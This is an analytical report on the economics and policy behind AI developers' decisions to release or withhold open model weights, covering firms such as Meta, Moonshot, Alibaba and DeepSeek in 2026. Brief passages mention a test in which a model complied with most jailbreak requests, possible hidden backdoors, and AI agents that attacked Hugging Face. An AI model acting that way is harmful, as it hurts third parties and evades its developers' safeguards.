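IBM can sell advice and software around its Granite models, but its consultants could do much the same work with a model from Alibaba or Mistral. Cloud companies such as Amazon can likewise rent out the chips that run Kimi K3 without having paid to train it. The complement argument therefore better explains why these companies want good open models to exist than why any one of them would spend billions on training one. Databricks stopped publishing large models once it could offer its customers other companies' models.

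### What a seller of model access gives up

A company that sells no complementary product may have little to replace the sales it loses by releasing a model's weights. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) represents this case with a general-purpose developer and a specialist firm that adapts its model. The two firms share the revenue while the model is closed. If the developer opens the model, it loses its share and gains only reputation, which the paper sets at some fraction of the model's performance. The developer therefore gains from opening the model only if the reputation is worth more than its share of the revenue.

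Open models currently bring in little money. Nagle and Yue found that closed models accounted for about 80% of the text processed through OpenRouter and over 95% of the revenue, though OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) cites a Mozilla report that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about 4% of the money. Krikorian is Mozilla's chief technology officer, and Mozilla signed the open letter in favour of open weights. The two sources cover different periods and measure use differently, but in both, developers of open models receive very little of the spending.

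These averages don't show how much revenue a particular developer would lose by releasing its weights. Nagle and Yue found that many customers keep paying for a closed model even when an open one is cheaper and better on benchmarks. They estimate that switching would have saved customers $24.8 billion in 2025. Possible explanations include the trouble of switching, trust in a familiar brand and reluctance to use foreign models. OpenAI and Anthropic benefit from all of these, so they have a lot of revenue to lose. A little-known developer with an equally good model probably couldn't sell it at the same price, so it would lose less by releasing the weights.

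Keeping weights closed may also help a developer take the lead, because selling access earns money to train the next leading model. Companies that release their weights have to find that money elsewhere. Closed developers might therefore end up ahead even if being ahead had no effect on anyone's willingness to release weights.

### Fear of distillation

*Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, considers whether AI companies can control the knowledge their innovations create. Distillation makes that knowledge harder to control, especially once a model's weights are public.

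The owner of a closed model can watch for distillation through its API and cut it off. Anyone with the weights can generate as many answers as their chips allow. They can also see the probability the model assigns to every possible next word, which is more useful for training a new model than the text alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica. This suggests that they consider distillation a serious threat even when the weights are private. An estimate of whether distillation would deter a release should therefore count only the additional copying that public weights would allow.

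Fear of distillation should matter most to the leading developers, since a competitor learns little from a model weaker than its own. It should also fade as a model ages. Meta's behaviour fits this, since it published the weights of Muse Spark Open only after introducing the stronger Muse Wonder. Financial Express reports that the licence for Muse Spark Open allows people to distil smaller models from it.

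Fear of distillation and the wish to protect sales would lead to the same behaviour, so Meta's record can't show which motive explains its decisions. Nvidia could provide a better test. If it trained a leading model and withheld the weights, it probably wouldn't be protecting sales of model access, because it earns its money from chips. But it could still have a reason other than fear of distillation, since it might not want to undercut the AI companies that buy its chips.

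### The effect of a lead over open models

Habibi tested statistically whether developers are less likely to release the weights of better models. His sample contains 86 language models with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which random guessing earns 25 points out of 100. He calculated each model's lead, which is its score minus that of the best open model available when it came out.

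He then fitted a linear probability model, a regression that treats the chance of release as a sum of separate effects. In the fullest version, the estimated chance is:

a constant − 0.010 × lead − 0.178 if the developer is for-profit + 0.210 if it is Google, Meta or Microsoft

The chance of release is therefore about one percentage point lower for each MMLU point of lead. The table shows the difference in this chance, in percentage points, compared with a nonprofit with no lead.

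| Developer | No lead | 10-point lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit | 0 | −10 |
| For-profit startup | −17.8 | −27.8 |
| Google, Meta or Microsoft | +3.2 | −6.8 |

A startup ten points ahead is 27.8 percentage points less likely to release its weights than the nonprofit, because its lead and its for-profit status both lower the likelihood. A Big Tech firm with the same lead is only 6.8 percentage points less likely than the nonprofit, because being Big Tech raises the likelihood by 21 percentage points.

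The estimates are imprecise. The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 3 to 39 points for the Big Tech effect and about 0.4 to 1.6 points for the effect of each point of lead. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because Habibi's standard errors don't appear to account for one company making many of the decisions in the sample.

Once Habibi accounted for a model's lead over the best open model, its score made almost no difference to whether the developer released the weights. "Distance from the frontier" is thus a slightly misleading name for what he measured, because a developer can trail the best closed model and still be well ahead of every open one. Habibi's result suggests that such a developer would be reluctant to release its weights.

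His explanation is that a company weighs faster improvement against immediate sales. In his theoretical model, a company uses a language model in its own products and can also sell access to outsiders. If it publishes the weights, the quality of the model in the next period is:

q′ = q + ψ × own computing + φ × outsiders' computing

Here q is the current quality, and ψ and φ measure how efficiently each group's work improves the model. If the company keeps the model closed, it loses outsiders' contribution, but it collects payments for access and can still publish later. Customers pay more for access when the free alternative is much worse. There can therefore be a threshold lead below which the company publishes and above which it doesn't.

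The theory also predicts that mid-sized companies are the most open. A small company has few products that a better model would improve, so it prefers to sell access. A company that owned nearly all such products would make most of the improvements itself and gain little from outsiders. Habibi places even the technology giants somewhere in the middle because language models have so many uses. In his data, IBM's patent applications covered only a quarter of the technical categories linked to generating text, and Microsoft's covered 12%.

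Another result is that outsiders' skill at improving open models benefits a company with a small lead but reduces the earnings of one with a large lead. A company with a large lead may therefore have a commercial reason to lobby for restrictions on open models, whatever it believes about safety.

Habibi's figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect today. The paper dates from January 2025, so it covers no releases from 2025 or 2026. The best models now answer about nine in ten MMLU questions correctly, which makes a ten-point lead over the best open model almost impossible. The analysis has no variable for the developer's country, although most of the strongest open models of 2026 are Chinese.

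The sample also includes small models. When Google keeps a flagship model closed and releases the weights of a weaker one, both decisions support the pattern, because the closed model has the larger lead. But these decisions are weak evidence of whether Google would release a frontier model's weights if it had no stronger model to sell.

### Whether openness pays in the long run

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, examined 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, using data from July 2023 to October 2025. They measured adoption by how many developers built on each model each month, and quality by Artificial Analysis's index, rescaled to 0–1.

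The study scored each model's openness on its weights, licence, training data, design, and how freely people can fine-tune and run it. All 95 models got full marks for weights, so their scores differ because of other factors, such as licence terms and disclosure. The study therefore can't show what happens when a developer publishes weights instead of keeping them private.

Greater openness increased adoption of weak models but not of the strongest ones. The effect on the logarithm of a model's relative share of use was:

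6.453 − 14.923 × quality

The estimated effect of openness on a model's share of developers reaches zero at a quality of about 0.43. The median model in the sample had a quality of 0.169 and the best had 0.575. Replacing a custom licence with a permissive one adds about 0.083 to the openness score. On these estimates, that would raise the ratio of the median model's share to the share of developers who used none of the models by about 39%, and lower the same ratio for the best model by about 16%.

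It seems odd that a better licence would drive developers away from a good model, and Jamison and Yu don't claim to have identified the cause. They suggest that strong models are often too large for people to run themselves, so users go through a cloud company and benefit less from openness. That would explain why a better licence helps a strong model less, but it doesn't explain as easily why the licence would hurt it.

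They estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost, so the rest of the return has to come later. In their model, developers who build on an open model produce data, bug reports and techniques that its owner can use in the next version. A hundred more such developers are associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the next version's quality, which is large compared with the median of 0.169. But this estimate is based on 62 pairs of successive models and is only weakly significant.

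Alibaba was the only company with a statistically clear short-term return, as one would expect of a company that sells hosting for its own open models. The estimates for Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The conclusion about long-run value depends on the assumption that the companies choose the most profitable degree of openness. Jamison and Yu can't observe what openness costs, so they pick the costs that best reproduce the companies' actual choices. If DeepSeek publishes partly because its founder values a culture of openness, the model may count that motive as expected profit.

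Jamison and Yu's study gives only limited support to the claim that developers release less openly near the frontier. They assumed an extra cost of openness that rises as a model approaches the frontier, but estimated it at about zero when they fitted their model. They caution that the cost may still exist, because openness already increases adoption less as quality rises, and the data can't separate the two effects. They did find that models closer to the frontier were less open, but every model in the sample had public weights, so the study can't show which developers withhold them.

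### When customers learn to use a model

Jamison and Yu assume that the developer learns from the people who build on its model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the customer learns instead. A company that builds a coding assistant on one model, for example, gradually finds out where the model fails and how to adapt it. This experience makes it cheaper to keep using the same model, so the company has a reason to stay. Xu, Wang and colleagues call this a data flywheel, although the underlying model doesn't improve.

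The theory has two periods. In the first, an established developer chooses a price and a degree of openness, and a customer adapts its model. In the second, a new developer offers an equally capable model. Openness makes the established model easier to adapt, which encourages use, but the published information also makes it easier to switch to the newcomer. The customer stays if:

k × first-period use ≥ first-period openness

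The number k measures how much the customer's experience with one model reduces the cost of continuing with it. As k rises, the established developer moves through three strategies:

- **Harvest:** When experience matters little, keeping the customer is too expensive. The developer charges a high price, opens the model fully and accepts that the customer will leave.
- **Defend:** When experience matters more, the developer keeps the high price but restricts openness so that switching is harder.
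- **Dominate:** When experience matters a lot, the developer cuts its price to encourage use. The customer then gains enough experience to stay even if the model is more open.

Openness can therefore fall and then rise as k increases. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the developer chooses the maximum openness of 1.5 until k reaches about 0.19, then cuts it to 0.32. Openness then rises gradually to 0.42 and jumps to 1.14 when k reaches about 0.24. The values in the example are invented, so only the pattern matters.

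The theory is useful as a warning against the simple rule that companies with loyal customers stay closed, but it is less useful for predicting frontier releases. It treats competing models as equally capable, so it leaves out the advantage of having the best one. It also treats openness as a matter of degree and includes documentation and tools as well as weights, so a company could follow the Dominate strategy by giving customers better tools while keeping its weights private.

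### When a developer would leave an all-closed race

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models developers that care only about how far they are ahead of or behind their best competitor, and leaves out revenue. In the model, a developer that publishes makes some progress through outside contributions and gains a better reputation, which helps it recruit. Its competitors gain too, because they can study and build on what it published.

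If every developer keeps its weights closed, one of them benefits from releasing its weights when it gains more from the release than its strongest competitor does. The table gives two examples with made-up scores.

| Developer that opens | Its own gain | Gain to its strongest competitor | Scores before | Scores after | Change in relative position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laggard | 3 | 2 | 80 against 100 | 83 against 102 | Improves by 1 |
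| Leader | 3 | 5 | 100 against 95 | 103 against 100 | Worsens by 2 |

The laggard opens because the gap shrinks from 20 to 19. The leader stays closed because its advantage would fall from 5 to 3.

If the laggard's release gave the leader 4 points, the laggard would stay closed too, so being behind isn't enough by itself to make a developer release its weights. Mladenovic and colleagues expect laggards to open because they assume that the leader learns little from a weaker model, while the model's developer still benefits from outside help. That assumption is plausible for a model a year behind, but less certain for one that is three months behind and comes with a detailed technical report.

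Only the strongest competitor matters in this model, so a laggard loses nothing by helping other laggards, as long as none of them overtakes the leader. For example, Moonshot would lose nothing by publishing a method that let Z.ai catch up with it. In reality, the two compete for customers and investors, so each has a reason to be cautious about helping the other, which the model omits.

The condition also applies to a world where nobody has published yet. Once Kimi K3.1 Pro is public, a developer with a weaker model helps its competitors very little by releasing it, because they can already study a better one. Developers should therefore be more willing to publish models that don't beat the best open one, which is also the prediction from Habibi's regression.

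### Meta's decisions in 2026

Meta appears at first to contradict the claim that developers behind the frontier release their weights. In April it withheld the weights of Muse Spark, a good model but not the best. VentureBeat reports that Muse Spark scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 53 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57 for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Capital Brief cites a Bloomberg report in which an unnamed Meta executive conceded that the model wasn't yet as capable as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in every area.

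But Muse Spark was probably ahead of the open models. Seven weeks after its launch, its ECI score was still about three points above that of Kimi K2.6, then the best open model. Meta's previous flagship, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored only 18 on the index where Muse Spark scored 52. So Meta released the weights of a model that few people would have paid for, and withheld its successor's weights once it had something to sell.

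Meta's plans for making money changed in the same period. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, Meta had opened its first paid API by July 2026. This removed one of its original reasons for openness. The better model and the new business came within months of each other, so we can't tell from Meta's change of policy which mattered more. The better model may also have led to the new business.

In early September, Meta also wouldn't say whether it would publish the weights of the newer Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

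Muse Spark Open no longer led other open models by the time Meta published it in October. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged it the strongest American open model "by quite some margin" but still behind Chinese models released months earlier. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as reasons Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, which by then was Muse Wonder.

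### Kimi K3 and other decisions

The next table compares decisions from 2026 with the prediction that developers withhold models that beat the best open one.

| Model | Developer's main business | Ahead of the best open model at launch? | Weights released by 3 December? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark (April) | Advertising | Probably | Not in its original version |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Model access | Yes | Yes |
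| Qwen3.8-Max (August) | Online retail and cloud | Probably not | Yes |
| Muse Spark Open (October) | Advertising | No | Yes |
| Muse Wonder (October) | Advertising | Yes | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | Model access | Yes | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Model access | Yes | No |
| Ergo (December) | Online retail and cloud | No | Yes |

Only Kimi K3 clearly breaks the pattern, but this set is small and hand-picked. The pattern must have exceptions, because the best open model would never improve if developers always withheld models that beat it. Z.ai released a new best open model with GLM-5 in February, and Moonshot did so with K3 and again with K3.1 Pro in November.

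Moonshot is also hard to explain with the revenue argument. It has no advertising or cloud business to support its models, yet it released K3's weights when the model was about three months behind the best closed ones. Habibi's regression would give a for-profit startup with a lead over open models the lowest chance of release among the developers in his sample.

Moonshot's decision to release the weights is less surprising given that its licence still lets it charge large companies that host the model, it lacked the computing power to serve every paying customer itself, and its earlier closed model had drawn little interest.

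Those circumstances could change, and so could Moonshot's position behind the leaders, which may matter most. K3 gave Anthropic and OpenAI little that they didn't already have, but the same release from a company in first place would help its closest competitors catch up. Closed models have led the field since GPT-3 in 2020, so neither Moonshot nor any other open developer has had to decide whether to publish the best model in the world.

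## How ownership and national policy affect release

The type of owner is a poor predictor of whether a developer releases weights. Moonshot and Anthropic both depend on venture investors and sell access to their models, but Moonshot releases the weights of its best models and Anthropic releases none. A developer's country seems to predict release better, since all four Chinese developers on the December list release the weights of strong models and most of the American ones don't. But national policy may explain less of this difference than it appears to, because the four developers closest to the frontier are all American and Chinese developers have fewer chips.

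### Founders and their investors

Owners can put pressure on a developer by voting, selling their shares or refusing to invest more. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so he can publish a model even if most other shareholders object, and he can reverse the company's release policy quickly. His control doesn't explain why the policy changed, because he had the same control when Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, withheld Muse Spark in April 2026 and published Muse Spark Open in October.

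DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and took no outside money until 2026. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that Liang owned nearly 90% of the company before that round and put in about $3 billion himself. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that the other investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, and that they have no votes and can't sell for five years.

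The exception was China's National AI Industry Investment Fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights. It put in about $150 million, according to Mint, after earlier plans in which it might have led the round. At a valuation of $50 billion, that buys about 0.3% of DeepSeek, which gives the fund almost no voting power. Beijing would therefore have to use its legal powers if it wanted to stop a release.

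Investors without votes can still refuse to fund the next model. DeepSeek soon needed more money, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports a second round of nearly $16 billion that included powerful state-backed institutions. Some first-round investors had already pushed DeepSeek to find more ways to charge users, and it expanded its teams working on AI agents. But Liang promised investors he would keep developing open-source technology, and DeepSeek then released V4.1 Flash in September with its weights on the first day. So far, outside money seems to have made DeepSeek work harder on products without making it less open.

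### Comparing developers with different owners

The Chinese startups allow the best comparison, because they sell similar products under the same government.

| Comparison | Ownership | Release decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot | Founder control against venture investors | Both publish their best models |
| Moonshot and Z.ai | Venture investors against public shareholders | Both publish their best models |
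| Z.ai before and after its listing | Private investors, then public shareholders | It published its main models in both periods |
| Moonshot and Anthropic | Venture investors in both | Opposite policies |
| Meta in 2024 and April 2026 | The same controlling founder | Opposite decisions |

Z.ai and MiniMax have both kept publishing models since they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, even though having public shareholders could have made them more cautious about giving models away. Z.ai published GLM-4.5 before its listing and GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 afterwards. MiniMax now publishes under tighter licences. Bloomberg has reported that Moonshot might also go public, but a listing alone would be weak evidence that it will stop releasing models.

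Alibaba has had public shareholders throughout its changes in release policy. It kept its Max models closed for years, released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, and then introduced a newer flagship without weights (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, November 2026). Qwen3.8-Max is therefore no longer a guide to Alibaba's current policy. Alibaba still counts as a releaser under the twelve-month rule, and it has until at least May 2027 to release the new flagship's weights within the six-month limit.

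Venture investors have opposing interests in open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60% of the venture money committed to American startups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). Funds that own shares in either company could lose a lot if free models push prices down. Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture firm, nevertheless signed the July letter in favour of open weights, and Axios thinks the firm probably expects open models to create demand.

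Investors also choose companies whose plans they like. Reflection's investors backed a company that intended to publish its weights, while Anthropic's backed one that sold access to its models. So even a strong link between the type of investor and the release of weights would not show that investors caused the policy. A forecaster learns more from what a developer told its investors than from whether they are venture funds or public shareholders.

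### China's support for open models

Xi Jinping has encouraged open source without attaching conditions, but other parts of the Chinese government have been more careful. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the planning ministry has tied sharing to compliance systems and that the standards body is drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models.

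Open models also give China influence abroad. Rakuten AI 3.0, a government-funded model that was Japan's largest when it came out in March 2026, is built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Homeland Security News Wire sees it as a way to spread Chinese models, but warns that such an institution could also ration access to them.

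State money is probably less important than this political support. RedMonk puts the national investment fund at $8 billion and lists Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai among the companies it helps to subsidise. The fund is less than a third of the $26 billion that Nvidia reportedly plans to spend on open models. It contributed $150 million to DeepSeek's first funding round, about 2% of the total. The fund may help Chinese developers train stronger models, but a training subsidy doesn't by itself give them a reason to release the weights.

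### Chip limits

A developer that is short of chips loses less revenue by publishing its weights. Suppose customers want to buy $500 million of access a year, but the developer has only enough chips to serve $200 million. If it publishes the weights and half of that demand moves to other hosts, the remaining $250 million is still more than it can serve, so it loses no sales as long as prices stay the same. With enough chips to serve every customer, it would have lost $250 million a year.

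This fits Moonshot, which had to turn away new subscribers after launching Kimi K3. Competition from other hosts would also push prices down.

Releasing weights may also help Chinese companies develop their models. In *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models*, Yoon argued in March 2025 that limits on Nvidia chips matter less if people elsewhere can improve Chinese models on their own hardware. She also predicted that Chinese companies might eventually restrict access to protect their intellectual property and earn revenue. The licences for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max partly do this, since they charge large hosts but let anyone download the weights.

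ByteDance and Baidu face the same American export controls as Moonshot but keep their flagship models closed, so chip limits can't fully explain why Moonshot releases its weights. ByteDance and Baidu both have large consumer products that can use their models, while Moonshot needed to attract users from outside. If chip limits matter as much as Moonshot's example suggests, a better supply of Chinese chips could make developers like Moonshot less willing to release weights.

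### Foreign distrust of Chinese services

Many foreign companies don't want to send their data to a Chinese provider. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* notes that the law requires Chinese developers to cooperate with state intelligence work. But a bank that downloads the weights can keep its data on its own machines. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that publishing weights and architectures has won Chinese developers trust and global adoption at the cost of revenue.

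Publishing the weights addresses concerns about where users' data goes, but not concerns about the model itself. In a 2025 US government test cited by the Manhattan Institute, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaking methods, compared with 8% for the American models. Users also can't rule out a hidden backdoor, although there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted one.

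Customers have adopted Chinese models anyway. Chinese open-weight models processed 1.2% of the text on OpenRouter in late 2024, and Chinese developers handled more than 45% by April 2026. American developers have less need to win trust by releasing weights, so the two countries' developers have different commercial incentives even without instructions from their governments.

### Beijing's draft export rules

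In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* says the limits might cover both open and closed models, but perhaps only future ones. Beijing already had the power to restrict releases but had not used it, so the article infers that officials had not yet been worried enough to do so.

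On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- Training took at least 10^26 operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
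- It ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities.

No Chinese model was known to meet the first condition when ChinaTalk examined the draft. The one trained with the most compute used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. But Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and Qwen3.8-Max all have more than 2 trillion parameters. The top-ten condition could cover many more models, because the rankings may measure usage, safety or training efficiency as well as overall performance.

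What happens to a model that meets a condition depends on how foreigners would use it.

| Use abroad | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| API or app | Not controlled |
| The developer runs the model in its own data centre abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| A foreign company gets the weights under a private agreement | Licence |
| The developer publishes the weights | Licence, possibly automatic |
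| The weights are already public | Exempt |

The draft therefore favours publishing weights over selling them privately. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) describes the procedure for open-sourcing as "immediate approval upon filing". Global Times is a state newspaper that was answering foreign criticism, so its assurance isn't strong evidence, but Akin describes the same planned exception.

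Consultation on the licences closed in mid-November, but a temporary registration requirement has been in force since 16 October. According to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the exports that must be registered include licensing model weights to a foreign user. It is less clear how the requirement applies to posting weights online. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing.

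Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, nineteen days after the requirement began. MiniMax has since announced plans to publish M4, which is also above the parameter threshold. The draft has not stopped large releases, but ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish before the rules become final, because weights already public would be exempt. Developers may therefore be less willing to publish in 2027 than releases in late 2026 suggest.

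Alibaba's closed flagship, reported in November, could be an early effect of the rules or a commercial choice. Transpacifica concluded that Alibaba's closed flagship in spring 2026 was probably company strategy, because DeepSeek and Moonshot kept publishing. The same reasoning applies to the November flagship, since Moonshot published a model even larger than Qwen3.8-Max that month.

Government concern may already be affecting what developers publish. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models after the ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools for attacking critical systems. Moonshot probably didn't have time to change its training in response, because it offered K3.1 Pro only a week after the proposal. The July meetings or the company's own concerns are more likely explanations. Either way, forecasters should expect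 fewer Chinese releases to qualify as frontier if they define the frontier by cyber skill rather than general ability.

The rules would matter more if Beijing stopped granting licences automatically. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese leaders loosen control when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. If that pattern holds, Beijing is most likely to restrict weights when a Chinese developer reaches the frontier. Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), so its largest models would clearly need licences. A single decision by Beijing could then stop the release of weights for all the strongest Chinese models.

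### Washington's proposed restrictions and the July letter

The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan supported open models as a strategic asset (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang makes X debut with urgent open-source AI plea*, 2026) and left the choice between open and closed release to developers. Less than a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 the following year, the Treasury secretary and the White House science adviser raised the possibility of sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models.

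Such a ban would not directly forbid anyone from publishing weights, but it would reduce what Moonshot could earn from American hosts and make its next release less valuable to the company. It could also create demand for American open models by removing the strongest competing models from American businesses.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted the industry's response on 24 July, an open letter that Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) describes as an attempt to prevent restrictions. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) credits Microsoft with organising it. The first version had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Reflection. Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

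James (2026) observed in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Meta is arguably an exception, because it had opened a paid API by July and had not published Muse Spark's weights. But commercial interest explains why many of the companies signed, as Shepard (2026) notes of Nvidia.

The signatories asked the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They didn't promise to publish anything, and the list of signatories is a poor guide to which developers release weights.

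| Developer | Signed by 3 August 2026? | Weights of its best known model public on 3 December? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Yes, on the first day | No |
| OpenAI | Yes, later | No |
| Google | Yes, later | No |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Yes, later | No |
| Amazon | Yes, later | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | No |
| Nvidia | Yes, on the first day | Yes |
| Thinking Machines | No | Yes |

Of the six American companies on the December list of capable developers, five signed, but only Amazon has published its best model. Thinking Machines published its best model without signing.

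### Proposed American laws

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, US lawmakers proposed a law that would require a "kill switch" for AI models, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). The effect on open weights would depend on the law's wording. Nobody can take back published weights, so a law that required control over every copy would in effect forbid American developers from releasing the weights of any model it covered.

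The Manhattan Institute proposes protecting AI developers from antitrust law in exchange for open-weight releases. The leading developers want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation by Chinese companies. Those that used it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of the risks. American releases are now irregular, so businesses can't plan around them.

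The published models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to release and of limited use to competitors. Manhattan Institute accepts that few models would meet all these requirements. Developers could compete on general ability without releasing their best models, since OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol is well ahead of the best open model. But OpenAI still sells Sol, and it would have to value cooperation more than those sales. If developers waited a year before publishing a model, it might still be useful to the public, but it would miss the six-month limit on release lag.

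The proposal would also leave out any developer that didn't want the protection. The offer might appeal to Anthropic, which wants action against distillation, but Anthropic has not released the weights of even its weakest old models. Unless Congress takes up the proposal, it is very unlikely to affect releases in the next year.

### The EU's exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer loses the exemption if it makes money from the open-source product. The exemption also doesn't cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Mistral Large 2 passed that level in 2024, and the largest Chinese models have used about twice as much.

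Qiu and colleagues represent such a law as a cost, p, that a developer pays if its model is less open than a set threshold. The developer opens the model if doing so would cost it less than p. If p is $10 million, for example, a developer would open a model if that reduced its profit by $5 million, but not if it reduced its profit by $1 billion.

The exemption may therefore encourage a small developer to publish a weak model. It encourages release much less at the frontier, where the lost sales are larger and the systemic-risk category removes the benefit anyway. Mistral, the EU's best-known developer, published its flagship Large 4, but its commitment to open models and its distance from the frontier explain this better than the AI Act does.

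### Does country predict release?

Eleven developers meet a one-year bar, counting Thinking Machines, which probably qualifies. All four Chinese developers count as releasers, as do three of the seven American developers, or four if Google's Gemma 4 was good enough.

Even this difference could be chance. Suppose country made no difference, and the seven releasers were a random selection from the eleven developers. The probability that all four Chinese developers would be among them is:

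(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (11 × 10 × 9 × 8) ≈ 11%

The difference gets smaller when the comparison takes distance from the frontier into account.

| Distance from the frontier on 3 December 2026 | American releasers | Chinese releasers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within three months | 1 of 4 | No developers |
| Between three months and a year | 2 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| The same range, if ByteDance and Baidu also qualify | 2 of 3 | 4 of 6 |

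Of the seven developers in the middle row, only xAI isn't a releaser. Three of the seven are American, so even if country made no difference, there would be a 43% chance that the one exception was American. ByteDance and Baidu may be missing from the row only because closed Chinese models get fewer outside tests. If they were added, two-thirds of the developers from each country would be releasers.

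A developer's country may have some effect on whether it releases weights, but comparisons of similar businesses are inconclusive. Amazon and Alibaba both sell cloud computing, and both published a strong model in 2026 after keeping earlier ones closed. But xAI and Z.ai both sell access to models at a similar distance from the frontier, and only Z.ai publishes its best one. Access to chips could explain that difference, since SpaceX, which owns xAI, has enough computing power to rent some to Reflection, while Z.ai reportedly delayed releases because it didn't have enough.

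Broader counts also show that Chinese developers have released large models more freely than American ones. The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, estimated in November 2025 that China and the United States each had about twenty developers publishing high-quality models, but that many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licences. The Manhattan Institute reports that 81% of Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters had one of two common permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones. However, most of the models in these counts are far from the frontier.

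The best evidence that a developer's country affects release is Moonshot's decision to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Four American developers had a model as close to the frontier in the same twelve months, but none of them released the weights of one. But Moonshot is a single company, with too few chips and an unusual history of failing with a closed model. Its decision doesn't show whether another Chinese developer would do the same, or whether Beijing would allow it if the model were the best in the world.

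## Estimating how many capable developers would release

In early December 2026, six developers had a model within six months of the frontier. Two of them, Moonshot and Amazon, had published the weights of such a model. An estimate for the coming year can start from rates like this one and adjust each developer's probability for its record and circumstances. The probabilities are easy to combine, but the result can be badly wrong if one government could stop several of the developers at once.

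### The release rate at each bar

The table shows how many of the capable developers are releasers, using the twelve-month rule. The first two columns use the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026. The December column combines several indices, so it is less exact.

| Distance behind the best model | End of 2024 | 1 September 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At most three months | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
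| At most six months | 2 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| At most a year | 5 of 9 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 11 |

The share of capable developers that release their weights falls as the standard for counting as capable gets stricter, from a little over half at one year to about a third at six months and none at three months. The pattern is similar on all three dates, even though most of the developers releasing weights changed between them.

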